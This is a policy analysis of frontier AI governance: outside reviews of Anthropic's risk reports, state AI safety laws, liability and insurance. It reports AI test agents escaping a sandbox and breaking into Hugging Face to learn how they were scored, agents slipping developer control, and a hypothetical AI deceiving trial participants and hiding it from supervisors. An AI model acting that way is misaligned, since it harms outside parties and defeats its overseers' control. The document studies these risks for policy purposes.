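Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under an outside limit, these findings would matter more than the agreement that risk was low, because a developer that has to show its risk is below 1 in 100,000 has not done so if its methods might miss a risk ten times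 higher.

METR (2026) had been harsher in May, finding that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much greater access, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When safeguards are tied to thresholds, a missed crossing is serious even if the overall risk is low, because the next safeguards may arrive late.

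Greater access did not give the public more to examine. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, but the redactions prevent outsiders from following Cotra's recommendation to judge evaluators by their evidence. A regulator could read the redacted material in confidence and at least check whether it supports the conclusions.

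Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, so its lack of power is a greater concern than its independence. METR could call Anthropic's report inadequate, but it couldn't make Anthropic write a better one before releasing a model.

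## Writing duties to the public into law

METR couldn't make Anthropic write a better risk report because no law required one. A legislature can require a company to protect the public, and it has four main duties to choose from, in rising order of strength:

1. **Publish.** The company must make its own risk limit public.
2. **Follow.** The company must keep to the limit it published.
3. **Take reasonable care.** The company must take the precautions that a sensible person would take to protect others, even if its own limit is looser.
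4. **Obey a legal limit.** The company must keep its risk below a level that a legislature or regulator has set.

The chlorine company's directors accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overdose each year, and the residual risk is 1 in 20,000. The company can meet a duty to publish its limit by posting the directors' figure online, and it meets a duty to follow that limit because its risk is lower. But it may breach a duty to take reasonable care. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, and the company declined to buy a $30,000 sensor that would have prevented nearly $100,000 of expected harm a year. The company's risk also exceeds the state water regulator's limit of 1 in 1,000,000.

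A court that makes this comparison counts the residents' losses in full, including any that the company could never pay for, which is the main advantage of a duty of care. The duty can also be stricter than a legal limit if the limit is lax and a cheap precaution is available, so a good law might include both.

### California's vetoed duty of care

California nearly adopted a duty of care. The Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm meant mass casualties from events such as a biological attack, or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill didn't specify how many casualties counted as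 "mass".

The developer would have judged first whether a risk was reasonable, but the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, which can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, whereas damages come after the disaster, when the company may be unable to pay.

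Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, but agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

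The message did not criticize the duty of care, but the replacement California enacted a year later dropped that duty and kept a test based on computing power.

### Three laws built on the developer's own framework

That replacement is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table compares these laws with SB 1047 and New York's original bill.

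| Law | What counts as catastrophic | Strongest duty | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Take reasonable care | The developer, then a court | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| New York's RAISE Act, original | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The developer, then a court | $10 million, then $30 million |
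| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Follow its own framework | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | Follow its own framework | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Follow its own framework, with a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |

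None of the five sets a legal limit on risk.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This improves on the Seoul commitments by making a voluntary promise enforceable. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

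But the law doesn't require the developer to publish a risk tolerance. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and how it applies safeguards, and it can do both without stating how much residual risk is acceptable. The developer in the precaution model could accept a 1 in 500 yearly chance of catastrophe and still comply. It could also loosen its framework later if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the law's opening findings, which impose no duty.

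The definition of catastrophic risk has a low cut-off, at about a twentieth of the thousand deaths used here, but it covers only three kinds of event:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model acting without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
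- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

A faulty update that poisoned two hundred cities by accident would probably be none of these, even if a frontier model ran the pumps.

The definition handles competitors better than some developers' policies do. A developer may disregard dangerous information that is already public only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore can't ignore a danger on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, which helps keep the baseline from drifting.

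Enforcement of SB 53 is weak. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 minutes of revenue. Violations may also be hard to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

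### New York's ban did not survive

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally went much further. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required them to put appropriate safeguards in place, and let the attorney general seek an injunction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but had already agreed with the legislature to change it. In an accompanying memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modeled on SB 53.

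The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops both the original's ban and its separate duty to prevent unreasonable risk. It covers somewhat smaller disasters than the original, but requires less of developers and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%.

The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce registration and can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. It is not clear that the office can set a maximum level of risk.

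### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Developers must register from January 2027. From January 2028 they must also publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes several protections against lenient audits. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

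Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this independent verification as the law's main advance over California's and New York's laws. Verification makes the duty to follow a framework much easier to enforce, but the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could pass the audit with a framework that allowed a 1 in 500 yearly chance of catastrophe, if its controls kept the risk at that level.

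A legislature could fix this by having the auditor also report whether the remaining risk is reasonable for the public. The auditor would then need much broader expertise and a standard to apply.

### When following NIST becomes a defense

A legislature can adopt a duty of care and then weaken it by accepting compliance with the AI RMF as proof of care. Colorado's original AI Act did this in part. It gave a defense to a business that followed the AI RMF or a similar framework, but only if the business had also discovered and cured its violation. The act also presumed that a business had taken reasonable care if it met the act's own duties. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the act, so a business can no longer rely on either provision.

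Suppose the law required the chlorine company only to comply with the AI RMF, and a poisoned resident sued. The directors could show that they had followed NIST's steps, including Map 1.5, under which they documented a risk tolerance of 1 in 100. If the court accepted this as proof of reasonable care, it would not ask whether 1 in 100 was reasonable, and the legislature would have made the directors' own limit the legal standard.

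The resident could fairly reply that the company hadn't followed the framework, since NIST tells organizations to choose a "reasonable" tolerance where no other rule applies and to stop when catastrophic risks are present. But the resident would then be arguing about how to interpret NIST's guidance instead of whether the company endangered people.

Texas has a defense similar to Colorado's old one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans building or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting people to hurt themselves or commit crimes. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. As in Colorado, following the framework is not enough on its own. Neither state wrote its defense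 for catastrophes, but a legislature could easily copy the wording into a law that covers them.

SB 53 offers no legal defense, but it can still let a developer set its own limit on risk. It requires the developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, which could include the AI RMF. The AI RMF leaves the limit to the developer, and SB 53 doesn't set one.

SB 1047 handled the problem better. Developers would have had to consider NIST's guidance, but the quality of their safety plans would have been "relevant but not conclusive" in court. Judges would also have compared a developer's plan with its rivals' plans. This comparison is risky because a plan can be better than average and still be poor if most of the industry's plans are poor. A federal appeals court dealt with this problem in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when it held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not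 carrying working radios, even though few other tugs had them.

A drafter who wants to reward companies for using a framework could write:

> Following a recognized risk management framework is evidence of reasonable care only if the organization also chose a reasonable risk tolerance, counting harm to people outside the organization in full.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

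The break-in is a clear example of harm to an outsider, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe. OpenAI decided how securely to run its test, and another company suffered when the security failed.

SB 53 fits the incident poorly. Most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to bring it out.

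On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under much older and more general law. He alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, roughly meaning that it unreasonably interferes with the community's safety, because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

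*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It told Boone that since the break-in it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It also said it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

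The nuisance claim matters more for the public than the deception claim. A company can avoid a deception claim by promising less, but that wouldn't protect it from a nuisance claim, which depends on the danger the company creates. If Bonta wins on nuisance, California could have something close to a duty of care for frontier developers without passing a new law. But a judge would have to decide whether a danger that has mostly not materialized so far is serious enough to count as a nuisance.

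Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

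This case looks harder to win. Private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general. The nonprofits are also asking a judge to stop a whole line of development rather than fix particular practices, though no legislature has decided how much risk is too much. Using executives' warnings against them could discourage them from giving more. Both cases were less than a month old in early December 2026, and neither appears to have produced a ruling on its main claims.

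### Vague standards and small companies

Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to any duty based on reasonableness. A developer can't know in advance whether a court will consider a 1 in 100,000 risk reasonable, so an honest company might hold back a useful model while a reckless one releases its own despite the legal risk.

Defenders of such duties can reply that doctors, drivers and factory owners already face the same uncertainty. An agency can also reduce it with guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which California would have issued every year under SB 1047. If that is still too vague, a legislature can set a numerical limit. Vagueness is therefore a better argument for adding a legal limit than for New York's approach of leaving the choice to developers.

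Critics also worry about the burden on smaller companies. thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, points out that the bill's main requirements applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million on computing power for a model, which excluded nearly every startup. The three enacted laws require frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the laws' main penalties apply only to large developers.

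These exemptions spare small companies paperwork but put the public at some risk. Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models could be dangerous, and a small company could build one. Small companies also have the least to lose, so they have the weakest financial reason to spend on safety. Exempting a company because it is small makes sense if its models are also less dangerous, so exemptions should depend on the models' abilities as well as the company's revenue.

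### Conflict among states and with Congress

So far, states have imposed similar duties on developers rather than a different set in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A developer can handle most of the remaining differences by following the strictest version, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. But New York's law is this close to the others because the state dropped its ban on unreasonable risk.

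Congress could override all three laws. SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In November 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). At the Illinois signing, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

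A federal law modeled on SB 53 would require every large developer to follow its own framework. If the law set a floor, states could still add a duty of care or a legal limit on risk. If it set a ceiling, states could not require more, and the developer's own limit would be the strictest one a state could enforce under AI safety law.

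## Making developers pay for the harm through liability and insurance

A legislature that can't agree on a risk limit can let developers keep choosing their own but make them pay for the harm they cause. In the precaution model, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm from a catastrophe would choose a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 500.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers a tax on danger, which would have the same aim. A tax works for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from one more ton. Nobody can estimate the damage from one more training run, but after an accident, a court can often trace it to a particular system.

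### Negligence and strict liability

Victims suing for negligence must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure hurt them, while under strict liability they only have to prove that the company's system caused the harm. Suppose the chlorine company had bought the backup sensor, taken every other sensible precaution and still poisoned 500 people. It would probably owe them nothing under negligence but would owe full compensation under strict liability.

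Weil prefers strict liability, partly because a jury wouldn't have to decide what careful AI development looks like. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods. A company that already follows the best known practice is unlikely to lose a negligence claim, even though that practice may not be good enough for very capable models.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, mainly because AI also benefits people other than its developers. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model worth releasing. A court judging negligence can weigh all the benefits against the harm. Weil would rather subsidize the benefits directly.

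Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether a developer that took every known precaution can be held liable for negligence. Weil thinks it can't, but Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it careless to release the model at all. A British judge reasoned this way in 1951, saying that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness when a model does something like theft or blackmail, which would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice.

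### When the company can't pay

Neither rule makes a developer take full account of harm that exceeds its assets, but Ramakrishnan, like Shavell, thinks negligence works better because a developer can avoid liability by taking care. In one of the article's examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The table shows what each level of safety would cost, including expected losses.

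| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to developer if liable | Cost to developer if found careful | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer spends $10 million, although $200 million would be far better for everyone. Under negligence, a court would presumably find spending only $10 million careless. The developer would then spend $50 million if it thought that amount had a better than 60% chance of satisfying a court, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can help.

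But on these figures, negligence doesn't encourage the $200 million level, although Ramakrishnan also expects it to. The developer would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, for a total expected cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million to be safe from lawsuits. A court that accepted nothing below $200 million could even make things worse, because the $50 million level would no longer protect the developer, which would go back to spending $10 million.

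### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Weil imagines an AI that runs a drug trial, tricks 100 people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is $2 billion of expected harm. Split among the 100 participants, that would give each of them another $20 million.

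The same idea can cover a risk that continues from year to year. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, which makes the expected harm $100 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a related accident whose damages the developer could afford. If the developer must pay $10 billion in punitive damages for each such accident, it expects to pay $100 million a year, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

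In general, the award should be

D = H × p/q

where H is the harm from the catastrophe, p is its yearly probability and q is the yearly probability of a related smaller accident. A developer with $100 billion can pay D for a $10 trillion catastrophe only if smaller accidents are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. If their yearly chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, D would be $1 trillion. The court could collect only a tenth of that, and the developer's expected payment would fall to $10 million a year.

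If no smaller accident comes first, the developer never pays, because the catastrophe itself bankrupts it. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the method fails in this case but sees no strong reason to expect such a case. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that some dangers give a warning. But there might be no warning from an AI that hid its goals until it could do enormous damage, or from a terrorist whose first successful attack was the catastrophe.

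A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. If it cut the yearly chance of a small accident from 1% to 0.1% and courts kept awarding $10 billion, its expected payment would fall by 90%. The correct award would rise to $100 billion, but a court would have to notice that the ratio between the two risks had changed.

The law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and Weil's participants would receive 200 times their compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but not override a constitutional limit.

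Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that juries' estimates would vary so much that a developer might get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety work. Weil replies that every way of reducing AI risk requires estimating it, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair reply to regulators who claim to know better than juries, but it doesn't make the awards more predictable.

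### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, because a bad accident could cost more than any utility could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. Since 2024, each US nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Total coverage is roughly $16 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,600 deaths at $10 million each.

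Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and the developer's liability would have three features:

- **Strict.** Victims would not have to prove carelessness.
- **Exclusive.** Only the developer would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue and insurers wouldn't have to cover several companies for the same event.
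- **Capped.** The developer would owe nothing above a fixed amount, which would keep insurance affordable.

Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay for harm, so a legal cap on liability need not favor them. Trout would set the cap well above a developer's assets and require insurance up to that amount. In the precaution model, $200 billion of insurance would double the developer's stake from $100 billion to $200 billion. If the premium accurately reflected the risk, the developer would reduce its yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, which is still 50 times the level that is best for everyone.

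Compulsory insurance also helps with overconfidence. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a loss they don't expect. Insurers can inspect a company before anything goes wrong. Nuclear insurers send engineers to examine plants and advise the owners. Many plant owners must also join the industry's own safety institute to get certain insurance. When a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute once shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, which helped get the top executives dismissed.

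Weil rejects nuclear power's capped liability as a model for AI because the public bears any harm above the cap. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI, so developers and their insurers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This objection is sound for harm above the cap, but removing the cap would help victims only if someone had the money to pay them.

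### Sending the bill to rivals or the government

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. The owners of US nuclear reactors already do this up to their cap. Suppose there are five developers with $100 billion each, and one causes a disaster that kills 30,000 people. At $10 million per death, the disaster would cost $300 billion. The responsible developer could pay a third of that, and the other four could cover the rest.

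The plan works by giving the other four developers a reason to watch the careless one, which can still lose only its own $100 billion. If the five could agree on safety measures and enforce them, they would treat a catastrophe as a $500 billion loss and each aim for a yearly risk of 1 in 2,500. They would need access to one another's safety information, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate legally.

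Friedman would normally make the responsible developer exhaust its own assets before its rivals paid anything, so that it couldn't take risks at their expense. Each rival's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Because those figures mostly measure a developer's size, a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one, and spending more on safety might not reduce its share.

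The whole industry together could pay only 5% of a $10 trillion loss. For harm that no private insurer could cover, Trout suggests that the government charge each developer a fee based on the risk of its training runs. If a developer had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, its fee would be $100 million a year. This equals the expected cost of Weil's punitive damages, but the developer would pay it even if no smaller accident ever happened.

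The government would set the fee by surveying independent experts and developers. It would pay more for answers that were surprisingly common, which in theory rewards honesty as long as most other people are honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answer when calculating its fee. The method needs more testing, and honest experts can disagree widely. If half of them put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and half at 1 in 1,000,000, the fee could be from $10 million to $1 billion.

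### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect.

Some of the best evidence that making companies pay for harm can reduce it comes from Texas. In the early 2000s, the state began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, typically of $25,000 to $250,000, toward the cost of cleaning up their wells. Small producers mostly had to buy these from a bonding company, which had reason to avoid reckless customers. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, and that these tended to be small firms with poor environmental records. Environmental results, including those related to groundwater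 pollution, then improved sharply, while the largest producers' output was unaffected.

The study supports compulsory cover for small AI companies, which have the least to lose and which state frontier laws mostly exempt. It provides less evidence about large developers. Insurers also have no past claims for AI catastrophes from which to estimate costs, whereas a bonding company knows roughly what it costs to plug a well.

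*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Its author, Trout, works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the answer. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where companies would otherwise have too little reason to be careful. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects the neighbors' houses. The homeowner may not care about that, but a company that insures the whole street does.

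The insurer must also have the means and the motive to control the risk. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only superficially and hide information. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points out that insurers also contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by guaranteeing mortgage investments they didn't understand.

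Trout recommends that the law require frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialist insurer that they own together. An insurer without competitors has no need to cut prices to win business, and sharing losses gives developers a reason to inspect one another. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

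### What insurers offered in 2026

Private insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. In January 2026, the organization that writes standard US insurance forms introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, the exclusion can remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. The insurer Berkley went further with an exclusion it labels "absolute", according to Jones Day's *AEye on coverage maximizing insurance for AI risks amid emerging exclusions* (2026).

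Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. In July, however, an expert told Insurance Journal (2026) that it might not be clear how widely insurers had adopted the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. By November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

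Companies can still buy insurance against some AI threats. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers expressly covered some threats and excluded others. Older policies didn't mention some threats, and others fell outside conventional private insurance. A policy that doesn't mention AI might pay, but the company may have to argue with the insurer about coverage after the accident.

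The largest losses are the hardest to insure. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb the losses from one company's AI failure, but not from a flaw in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

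An exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company must pay for the excluded accidents itself. But if the chlorine company used generative AI and its policy excluded the poisonings, the residents could recover only what the company owned. If nobody sold catastrophe insurance, a law requiring it would amount to a ban, so a legislature would probably have to help create the insurer first.

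### Passing the cost to customers

Developers might respond to liability by raising prices instead of improving safety. In Tsoy's October 2026 model, if the law moves part of the existing liability from the businesses that use an AI system to its provider, the provider raises its access fees to match. Safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same.

Liability for harm that nobody paid for before gives the provider and its customers more to gain from preventing accidents, but it also makes the AI less profitable, which reduces what they can invest in safety. Tsoy finds that safety investment rises if it can prevent most of the new costs, and may fall if it can't.

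The model assumes a single provider, similar customers and an AI that doesn't let one business drive the others out of the market. It also excludes catastrophes, so it can't show that developers would pass on the cost of one. Nobody now pays for most harm to strangers, so the result for new liability is the more relevant one. A developer that passes on its whole insurance premium can still gain by becoming safer if the insurer then lowers the premium and the developer can undercut its rivals.

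### How much liability can do

Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. By Weil's account, they think liability should mostly fill gaps until government agencies regulate frontier AI. They doubt that liability can deal with very large harms, worry that courts will adapt too slowly, and expect some developers to press ahead regardless of the legal risk.

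Weil replies that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies building them, and would have to write safety rules before anyone knew which rules worked. Liability lets developers find the cheapest way to reduce risk. To deal with slow courts and reckless developers, Weil would have legislatures settle the liability rules in advance and require more insurance for more dangerous models.

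In a later article, Ramakrishnan objects that liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests its model thoroughly creates documents that victims can use against it. The company may also prefer to let anyone download the model, because an attack using a downloaded copy is harder to trace back to the company than one made through a service that keeps records. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, because victims would still have to prove what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts must have the power to check developers' safety work in advance.

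Weil has the better argument for accidents that courts can trace to a developer and that the developer can pay for. For larger ones, van der Merwe and colleagues are right that lawsuits are not enough, and Weil partly concedes this by proposing to require insurance. The requirement would stop a developer from releasing its model if it could neither buy cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself. An insurer would in effect license models, and it would decide how much risk to accept based on what it could lose. If it covered $200 billion of a possible $10 trillion loss, it would have no financial reason to consider the other 98%.
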